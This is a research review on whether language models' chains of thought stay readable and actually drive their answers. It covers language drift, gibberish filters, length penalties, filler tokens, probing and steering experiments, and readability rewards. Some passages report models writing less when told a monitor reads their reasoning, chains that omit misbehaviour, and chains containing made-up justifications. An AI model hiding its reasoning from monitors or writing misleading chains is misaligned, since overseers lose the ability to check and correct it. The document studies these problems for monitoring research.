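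Sceptics reply that o3 is the exception. Chains from Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other families are much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, having to solve problems only weakly constrains a chain's style, so the style depends on the starting model and the details of training. A related view is that most terse or clumsy text in chains copies the way people write hasty notes.

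| | Drift is the default | o3 is an exception | Odd text copies human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained with no pressure on the chain's style | Meanings shift in most of them | Most stay readable | Chains are terse but resemble human notes |
| A new model that inherits nothing from o3 | New oddities appear | The odd vocabulary disappears | Any odd text has human precedents |
| Abbreviations | They may become private | They vary with the training recipe | They follow human habits even when these save nothing |

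The first row would settle most of the argument, but developers seldom disclose how they treated the chain. When a model's reasoning is readable, someone who believes in drift can assume that the developer applied a countermeasure. If this is assumed of every readable model, no observation could count against the theory. Anthropic's models, for example, are not a clean case. Their chains are mostly in clear English, but the company has said that it directly rewarded the chains of earlier models, and it trained later models on those chains before reinforcement learning. It also accidentally exposed some later models' chains to the graders.

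R1-Zero is a better test because it was trained without SFT or a reward for readable language. Its chains were sometimes hard to read but contained nothing as strange as o3's vocabulary. This counts against the idea that an outcome reward soon makes chains unreadable. It doesn't rule out slower shifts in meaning, because people noticed the change in "watchers" only after a careful search, and a judge that scores general readability would probably miss it.

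### Gibberish at Meta

The best evidence from outside OpenAI is a short passage in *CWM* (2025), Meta's technical report on a model it trained for programming with a variant of GRPO. Meta found that gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became less common early in training. Later it could increase again because some outputs containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. This happened especially on software engineering tasks, in which the model works through up to 128 rounds of reasoning, commands and edits.

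The later rise shows that the pressure against gibberish can weaken or reverse, plausibly because a model can write useless text during a long programming task and still succeed. If it has already found the bug and made the right edit, a page of nonsense before the next command may not affect whether the tests pass.

Meta stopped the increase by discarding every output that contained a token that was both rare and very unlikely in its context. The vocabulary had 128,256 tokens, numbered roughly from common to rare, and the filter considered only those numbered above 100,000. It rejected an output if the model had given such a token a log-probability below

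$$-\log(128{,}256) - 2$$

which is a probability of about one in a million. A model that chose tokens completely at random would give each one a probability more than seven times as high. Meta tuned these thresholds so that the filter would rarely discard sensible text.

*CWM* thus confirms that an outcome reward can reinforce gibberish in practice, but it doesn't report how common the gibberish became. Meta's gibberish also seems different from o3's vocabulary. The model itself assigned the gibberish a low probability, which suggests that it was an accident of random sampling, but a model that habitually calls its graders "watchers" probably assigns that word a high probability. Meta's filter would miss the word for that reason, and also because the word isn't rare enough.

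### A proof that rewards permit drift

Sullivan and Koller tried to settle part of the question mathematically. They compare a model $\pi$ with $P$, an idealised distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt $x$, and define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

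$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts what people write. It becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people often write.

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem states that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. A model can make human-like chains arbitrarily improbable and still answer equally well. They also prove that SFT does limit drift, assuming that each stage of SFT predicts the example texts at least as well as the stage before. Under that assumption, the model can never make any of those texts arbitrarily improbable. But the limit can be very large, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular SFT run may drift further than a particular RLVR run. The second theorem is therefore compatible with the loops that appeared in o3 after safety training.

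In a third theorem, Sullivan and Koller show that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep improving models with RLVR. But their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the chain. Suppose that people get a question wrong 20% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the chains people write but is wrong only 1% of the time. Its drift is 0.43. If it is wrong one time in a million, its drift is 2.26, and drift grows without limit as errors disappear, even though every chain is still in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this still counts as drift, because a model that writes people's mistaken reasoning and then gives the right answer must be using the words differently. But the model might just be ignoring what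 it wrote. A model could also write correct reasoning that people seldom think of, which would differ from human text without being hard to read. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that keeping reasoning readable limits performance.

Drift may not occur even when nothing limits it. Sullivan and Koller point out that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They suggest that drift appears mainly on tasks that are new to a model, where it can't succeed just by making its existing behaviour more consistent.

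They tested this on three small models, using word problems from primary-school mathematics. They did five training runs per model with RLVR and five with SFT. To measure legibility, they gave other small models part of a chain, without the question, and asked them to guess the original model's answer. The chain counted as legible if those models guessed well.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility of RLVR chains relative to SFT chains |
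|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Much of the Qwen model's improvement came from learning to stop, because the untrained model could already solve many of the problems but kept writing new questions after it had answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn the task almost from scratch, and RLVR made their chains less legible than SFT did, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models from separate RLVR runs were also worse at following one another's chains than models from separate SFT runs, which suggests that each RLVR run had changed the chains in a different way.

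These results fit the hypothesis but support it only weakly. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, and that model may differ from the others in many other ways. The legibility test also can't distinguish strange language from bad reasoning, because a reader who understands every word of an illogical chain will still struggle to guess its conclusion. Guessing is easier with the SFT models, which were trained on worked solutions that reach the answer in orderly steps. In one chain, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the words refer to, but small models that fail most problems make such mistakes anyway. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their chains became as unreadable as the worst samples from leading models.

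### Shorthand and length penalties

Long chains of thought cost money to generate, so many developers add a *length penalty*, a small deduction from the reward for each token. The penalty directly favors shorter chains, so training can change how the model writes.

In GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can have a strong effect. Suppose a group contains two correct outputs, one with 4,000 tokens and one with 5,000, and the developer deducts 0.01 from the reward of 1 for every 1,000 tokens. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.95. Their average is 0.955 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Without the penalty, both advantages would be zero. Once a model answers most of its training questions correctly, length may become the main reason its outputs receive different rewards. Some developers avoid this amplification.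 Meta didn't divide by the standard deviation when training its programming model, so the same two advantages would have been only +0.005 and −0.005.

DeepSeek used a length penalty for V3.2, and the model's reasoning chains do look compressed. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, a chain typically begins in nearly complete sentences, then drops verbs, leaves out the spaces in lists and shortens the animals' names. This might look like the start of a private code that packs more meaning into fewer tokens.

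Counting the tokens suggests otherwise:

| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

Writing "Dg" for "Dog" saves a person one letter but takes the model an extra token, because its vocabulary has a single token for the common word and needs two for the unusual abbreviation. One passage took 92 tokens with abbreviations and 89 with the names written out. This pattern fits imitation of human notes better than a code optimised for the length penalty. The mistyped Chinese words in V3.2's chains also suggest imitation, since they resemble the slips of people typing quickly.

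This explains the abbreviations better than the missing verbs. Leaving out "is" saves a token, so a length penalty can reward it directly. The penalty may also have promoted the note-taking style as a whole, including its useless abbreviations, because three extra tokens in a passage of 92 matter little when the lengths of whole chains differ by hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Reasoning learned from human writing can still be unreadable to people. Somebody else's hurried notes are often incomprehensible, and a model could drift towards very dense notes without inventing new words. Sullivan and Koller describe an experiment in which researchers instructed models to compress text. People couldn't read the results, but models could still use them with little loss. The models needed no further training to do this, so a stronger length penalty might lead them to use this ability.

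### Can a weaker model follow the reasoning?

Legibility depends on the reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether much smaller models could use a reasoning chain. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions. They then gave two models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, increasingly long portions of each chain and recorded how often they reached the right answer. A chain scored well if the smaller models did well on average across all the portions.

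| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping smaller models (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

The evidence that accuracy and legibility generally conflict is weak. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most concise models tend to write the least helpful chains. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, which barely changed when they controlled for length. But the overall rankings of the 12 models give a weaker correlation of about −0.17, and two of the four most accurate models are among the top three for helpfulness.

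Conciseness seems to matter more. GPT-OSS-120B and Magistral-Small write short chains with little repetition, and both rank near the bottom. A strong model can skip steps that a weak one needs. A chain that skips such steps contains no strange words, and an expert might prefer it.

R1's third place is also relevant to the hosting dispute, because very small models could hardly have learned so much from its chains if a fifth of them had been gibberish. But Roytburg and colleagues used only questions that all the large models had answered correctly, which would have excluded many of the worst chains.

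### What developers report about current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This is a much milder problem than o3's loops, but it is a change that believers in drift would predict, and it occurred in a family of models known for clear chains of thought.

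Users have noticed a similar style in what Claude models write to them, and some call it "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. The plain version is shorter, so pressure to save tokens is an unlikely explanation here too. A programmer can understand the original sentence, though it is irritating to read.

OpenAI's recent reports deal mostly with chains of thought that leave things out, rather than chains that nobody can read. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's chains are less likely than those of earlier models to reveal misbehaviour, and that the model can do many more tasks without a chain. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its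 chain, the model sometimes wrote much less. On its launch page, OpenAI attributes the decline in what the chains reveal to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) discussed the change in terms of "neuralese", an information-dense medium that people can't read. The results in the system card concern reasoning that the model never writes down, rather than reasoning written in a private code. Written reasoning can therefore be legible and still leave out what a monitor needs to know. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling the contents of its reasoning, which Anthropic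 considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Astra could also help settle the argument about drift. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the model's chains. If a count like the one for o3 showed that they use ordinary vocabulary, that would be evidence against drift as the default. New words with private meanings would be evidence for drift, unless Astra learned them from the chains of earlier models.

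## Does the answer depend on the reasoning written before it?

Astra can do many tasks without writing out a chain of reasoning, so it is unclear what the chain contributes when a model does write one. Experimenters investigate this by cutting the chain short, altering it or examining the model's internal state.

### How a useless chain can precede a right answer

A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Those layers may already have produced the answer by the time the model has processed the last word of the question, in which case the written reasoning makes no difference. The model may also still be computing the answer while it writes. Each new token sends the computation through the layers again, and later tokens can use the internal results from earlier positions. Those results needn't match the written words, so a model could write "let me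 consider this carefully" while adding two numbers it never mentions.

Cutting the chain and replacing its words should therefore have different effects:

| Where the answer comes from | Cutting the chain short | Replacing its words with meaningless ones |
|---|---|---|
| The model had it before it wrote anything | No change | No change |
| The model computed it internally while writing | Accuracy falls | Little change |
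| The model worked it out in the words | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

Some models settle on an answer very early. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Cox and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal state just before the first token of the chain. On most tasks the probes predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then pushed the internal state towards a different answer (*steering*). This changed the answer in more than half of cases, and the chain either failed to support the new answer or contained made-up support for it.

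Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when reasoning models had to decide whether to call an external tool. Steering the models' early state reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the reversal. At the low end of that range, most decisions stayed the same, so steering the early state does not always determine the outcome.

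### Two measures

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) proposed one measure of whether a model relies on its chain of thought and another of whether a different model can follow it.

For *causal importance*, the experimenter cuts a chain of $T$ tokens after the first $k$, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. After the full chain, that probability is $p_T$. The score is the average difference between the two over all the cuts:

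$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Yu and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives a scale from 0 to 1, while natural logarithms would make every value about 31% smaller.

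Suppose that a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full chain but only 0.1 after the first token. In base 2, $H(0.1)$ and $H(0.9)$ are both 0.469 and $H(0.5)$ is 1, so the divergence is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$. Here are two chains of five tokens each:

| Tokens kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A: probability of the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
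| Chain A: divergence | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.397 | 0 | 0 | 0.292 |
| Chain B: probability of the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Chain B: divergence | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

The model needs most of chain A to reach its answer. With chain B it would almost certainly have given the same answer anyway.

To measure *sufficiency*, a program first deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word in the chain. GPT-4o-mini then follows the chain to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues call this test permissive because a chain can pass with steps missing. But it is demanding in one respect, since a chain that mentions "the second row" of a matrix without copying out the numbers may fail, even though anyone who has the question could follow it. The choice of the model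 that follows the chain seems to matter little, since GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same scores.

### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues applied these measures to Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, before and after RLVR. They trained it separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can generate and grade. Each run used 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They chose tasks the model could sometimes solve before training, so that it had something to learn from.

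Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. The experiment shows that RLVR can improve answers without improving the chains. It doesn't show that RLVR generally makes chains less important, because neither measure fell on most tasks.

One task was to apply a list of operations, such as mirroring and cropping, to a small grid of numbers. The model became more accurate, but its chains shrank to general plans that left out the intermediate grids. On a geometry task, by contrast, its chains came to include the slopes and line equations that led to the answer. The most extreme chain came from Llama-3.2-3B, another model in the study, on a number puzzle called Futoshiki. By the end of training, its entire chain was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

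Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all the tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but only weakly with gains in causal importance (0.17), and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. The 50-point mark isn't a sharp threshold, because both measures also rose when Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH collection, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems are probably too hard for the model to solve without working through them.

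Tasks with high scores before training tended to have high scores afterwards, with correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This would be expected if training mainly reinforces the kinds of reasoning the model already writes. Yu and colleagues also raised both measures by changing the training.

### Training the same model to answer directly

Yu and colleagues take a causal importance close to zero as a sign that the model had effectively chosen its answer before writing the chain. But the score also depends on where in the chain the model settles on its answer. Suppose that the first 10 tokens of a 100-token chain raise the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other 90 leave it unchanged. Only nine cuts then change the probability, and causal importance is about 0.05, although the model needed those 10 tokens. If training adds useless text after that point,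 the score falls even though the model relies on the early part as much as before.

As a control to help separate these cases, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately, without a chain of reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason scored 0.053 lower than the model trained to answer directly, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, it scored 0.18 higher.

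This control is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to a damaged chain. On the low-scoring tasks, a model could learn to answer just as well without writing any reasoning first. An outcome reward therefore puts little selection pressure on the chain, and nothing removes useless text. The control can't prove that the model trained to reason ignored its own chains, since the model trained to answer directly may have learned another method. But together with the chains' low causal importance, it makes that the most likely explanation.

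The version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved for the version with 7 billion. Even the largest of these models is small, and the puzzles are short compared with the problems developers use to train leading models.

### Larger models and harder questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: by using a probe on the model's internal state, by forcing the model to answer on the spot, and by having another model read the chain so far and report an answer only if the text had indicated one.

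The result depended on the questions. MMLU-Redux consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of which mainly test recall. On these questions, the probe and the forced answers were usually right from the start, long before the reader could name an answer. On graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

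Small models needed their chains on questions R1 could answer immediately. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, the probe began near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. How hard a question is for a particular model therefore determines whether its answer depends on the chain. As models improve, they will probably need a chain for fewer of the questions people ask.

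*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) kept only chains that a model clearly needed, discarding cases where the model was right without a chain or where the chain raised its confidence by less than 0.5. In the remaining chains, the answer usually settled abruptly. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, the most influential sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next. This jump came 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's chains, depending on the test, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma model's.

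These figures confirm the problem with averaging over cuts. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at that point, the Gemma chains would have a causal importance of only about 0.07 to 0.12, even though Scalena and colleagues selected them because the model needed them.

Scalena and colleagues also altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on AIME problems, by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the point where the answer settled, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. So the model does use the numbers it writes down on hard mathematics, which rules out a purely internal computation. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later steps have little to no effect is a little too strong.

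In the later steps, the model often appears to question its answer and check it again. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the shift came at the same moment as the words. A model may write "wait" more often on questions that are difficult for it, and still sometimes write it after its answer is settled.

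### What a cut chain measures

A cut chain is unusual input for a model. Yu and colleagues cut after individual tokens, so many of their shortened chains stop in the middle of a sentence or even a word. If the unusual input alone makes the model less sure of its answer, the causal importance score will be too high. This is a reason to doubt high scores more than low ones.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group, object in *CRoS* that cutting the chain also removes information, so a high score may reflect the loss of a useful cue rather than reliance on the reasoning. They propose shuffling the lines of the chain instead, which keeps the content of every line, and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes.

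Shuffling has the opposite weakness. A model adding up the primes below 20 might list them on separate lines and then give the total. It would need the list, but the order of the lines would hardly matter, so the shuffling score could be close to zero. Shuffling tests whether the answer depends on the order of the steps, while cutting tests whether it depends on the steps being present at all. It also isn't obvious that a useful cue should count as a distortion, because a chain can help by supplying information the model would otherwise lack.

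### Thinking in dots

To separate the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of the extra computation it allows, researchers replace the reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Early tests on commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 found no benefit from filler tokens.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this was not a limit in principle. They trained a tiny model to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit and ignoring carries. With lists of 12 items, it was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time with dots before the answer. The model can use each dot to add up one pair of items, and its next layer can then check whether a third item completes the sum. The model learned to do this when its training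 also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. It did not learn from dots alone, and it failed in eight of nine runs when each step in the written solutions depended on the last.

Newer models can use filler without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised this to 51%, and repeating the problem five times did about as well. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model solved 90.6%, so filler gave it roughly an eighth of the benefit of reasoning in words. Several other recent models also improved, including Claude Opus 4, which rose from 37% to 44% on the same problems. But on arithmetic, some models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gained nothing from filler, and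 Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32%.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains. With filler, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. They also used the logit lens to look inside the model as it answered questions such as the sum of two elements' atomic numbers. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones and the total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the total did not.

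To check that the model uses these hidden values, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal state at the dots from one question to another. In a test with a single remembered fact, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might give for the second question. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were all the same, so only the hidden values could have caused these changes.

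A chain of nonsense could in principle help a model in the same way, though disordered text may be worse than dots. Jumbled counting and alphabet sequences helped DeepSeek-V3 less than orderly ones, by about 10 points on one task. Filler also can't extend a series of calculations in which each depends on the one before. A model has a fixed number of layers, and a dot is the same whatever those layers have computed, so more dots only allow more calculations side by side. A word that the model chooses can carry a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next step can begin. For problems that need many steps in order, the written tokens therefore have to carry information, though not necessarily in a form people can read.

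### Learning from the wrong reasoning

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs to learn from correct reasoning. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples included a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. Because A\* follows exact rules, a program could check every step of the records that the models later wrote.

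For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record for a different maze. The solutions remained correct. They did this with two types of maze, and then trained the models further with GRPO:

| Training examples | Correct paths before GRPO | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid records among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes, right records | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1%, then 98.2% |
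| Branching mazes, swapped records | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, then 0% |
| Cave-like mazes, right records | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1%, then 43.4% |
| Cave-like mazes, swapped records | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, then 0% |

The models with swapped records did at least as well as the others, and much better on the cave-like mazes. But they still needed something before the solution, since a model trained on branching mazes without records found only 10% of the paths. A plausible reason is that the records provide extra room for computation, as with filler tokens, but the researchers didn't test this by cutting the records. Consistency also seems to matter, since when only some of the records were swapped, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Perhaps a model does badly when it can't distinguish records it should use from those it should ignore.

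*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar result in pre-trained language models. Llama and Qwen models learned question answering better from incorrect reasoning than from correct reasoning, as long as the final answers were right.

These results are mostly about imitation. SFT trains a model to reproduce the example chain whether or not the chain helps it, so the model can learn to write a useless record and separately learn to find the path. In RLVR, the model writes its own chains, and the reward reinforces those that precede correct answers more often. The swapped records therefore show that a model can do well with an irrelevant chain, but not that an outcome reward would lead it to write one.

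During the GRPO stage, the model trained on the right records became much more accurate on the cave-like mazes, while the share of valid records nearly halved. On the branching mazes, validity rose slightly. An outcome reward can thus erode valid reasoning that a model has already learned, but it doesn't always do so. The validity test is very strict, because a single illegal step in a record of thousands of tokens makes the whole record invalid, so many of the invalid records may have been mostly correct.

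### Can another model use the chain?

A model's answer may depend on its chain of reasoning even if that chain is of little use to other models. Altering the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains changes its answers, yet Roytburg and colleagues ranked it ninth of twelve models by how much their reasoning helped much smaller ones. The ranking changed little when the researchers counted only the portions of the chains before the right answer first appeared, which suggests that it didn't depend mainly on small models copying stated answers.

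Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether chains that help small models are easier for small models to check. In one test, a larger model inserted a wrong answer halfway through a chain and carried it through to the end. On mathematics, models whose chains were more helpful tended to be those for which a larger share of a small monitor's alarms were justified, with a correlation of 0.90. With naturally occurring errors, the correlation was 0.87. On graduate-level science, the relation disappeared once the researchers controlled for chain length, perhaps because the monitor lacked the knowledge to check the facts. Each correlation is based on about a dozen models, so the exact values are uncertain.

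The differences between models were large. The small monitor was scored on both missed errors and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.90 on R1's mathematics chains with inserted errors and 0.85 on those with natural errors. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model in the study, it scored 0.83 with inserted errors and 0.47 with natural ones. Existing learned reward models would do little to correct this, because their scores for correct chains were almost unrelated to how much those chains helped a smaller model.

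## Can the reward be changed so that the reasoning stays readable and sound?

Developers who want better chains can either reward something about the chain itself or shape it before RLVR begins. They have tried both, and the remedies target different properties of the chain:

| Change to training | What it measures | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency reward | Share of words in the target language | Legible chains |
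| Readable examples before RLVR | Nothing, because the model imitates them | Legible chains |
| Causal importance reward | How far the answer depends on the chain | Chains the model relies on |
| Sufficiency reward | Whether another model needs the question as well as the chain | Legible chains |
| Process reward | The quality of each step | Valid chains |
| Prover-verifier game | Whether a small model finds a solution convincing | Legible solutions |

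### Rewarding a single language

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for the language consistency reward, which DeepSeek added to R1's rewards for accuracy and format:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain}}$$

If 100 words of a 1,000-word chain are in another language, the chain scores 0.9 instead of 1. Mixing languages this much therefore raises the average reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

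Smaller amounts of language mixing lower the reward much less. Li and colleagues found that 0.38% of R1's text on Chinese problems was not in Chinese, which would lower the reward by about 0.004. If borrowing English terms raised accuracy by half a percentage point, the gain would outweigh that loss. This may be one reason R1 still mixed languages on 27% of those problems.

GRPO can make the deduction matter much more than this suggests, just as it amplifies a small length penalty. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, 15 chains are entirely in English and one is 90% English. The rewards then differ only because of language, and the mixed chain gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer would get among 15 correct ones. In a group with eight right and eight wrong answers, the same deduction lowers a chain's advantage by only about 0.2. The reward therefore discourages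 mixing most strongly on questions the model already answers reliably.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained to imitate R1. The language consistency of the model's chains of thought gradually fell during reinforcement learning without the reward, but stayed stable with it. The reward left scores on a mathematics benchmark about the same and slightly lowered scores on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek doesn't explain the drop, but one possible cause is that programming keywords are mostly English, so a Chinese chain of thought about code may lose reward for including necessary keywords.

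The test is also some of the better evidence that RLVR itself increases mixing, because the two runs differed only in the language reward. But it covered only one small model, which had learned its style from a larger one.

The language reward doesn't depend on what the words mean. A chain consisting of "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" is all English, so it would earn the full reward of 1. A model could also offset language mixing with padding. Adding 1,000 words of useless English to a 1,000-word chain with 100 foreign words would raise its language reward from 0.9 to 0.95, although the foreign passages would be as hard to read as before.

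### Readable examples before RLVR

DeepSeek also changed R1's starting point by using SFT on "cold-start" examples before any reinforcement learning. To make these examples, it used R1-Zero to generate several chains for each of thousands of questions, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. It used simple rules to filter out chains that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and DeepSeek gave their versions to DeepSeek-V3 as a guide for rewriting more. Its instructions to DeepSeek-V3 included translating the reasoning into the language of the question. People then checked the results.

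After the first round of reinforcement learning, which included the language reward, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples from the resulting model. It again kept only those with correct answers, and removed chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, trained the base model on the full set and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

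The scores at each stage give a rough idea of the cost:

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start examples | After first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
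| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The 19-point fall on the AIME may not be due to readability, since at that stage the model had only imitated a few thousand examples, while R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the fall to the small number of examples. The final R1 slightly outscored R1-Zero on the AIME and far outscored it in programming contests, but stayed 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad and 4 points behind on graduate-level science. Making the chains readable may have caused those gaps, but DeepSeek also used much less computation on R1's own training, about 41,000 GPU hours compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. The results in the table aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

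DeepSeek's filters checked the answer and the format, so a chain that reached the right answer by a wrong step could pass. Rewriting the chain would then make the wrong step easier to read. DeepSeek also made R1 write "I" much more often, because it thought users would find this more engaging. R1-Zero had usually written "we" or avoided the first person. The company warns that the new style mostly reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much.

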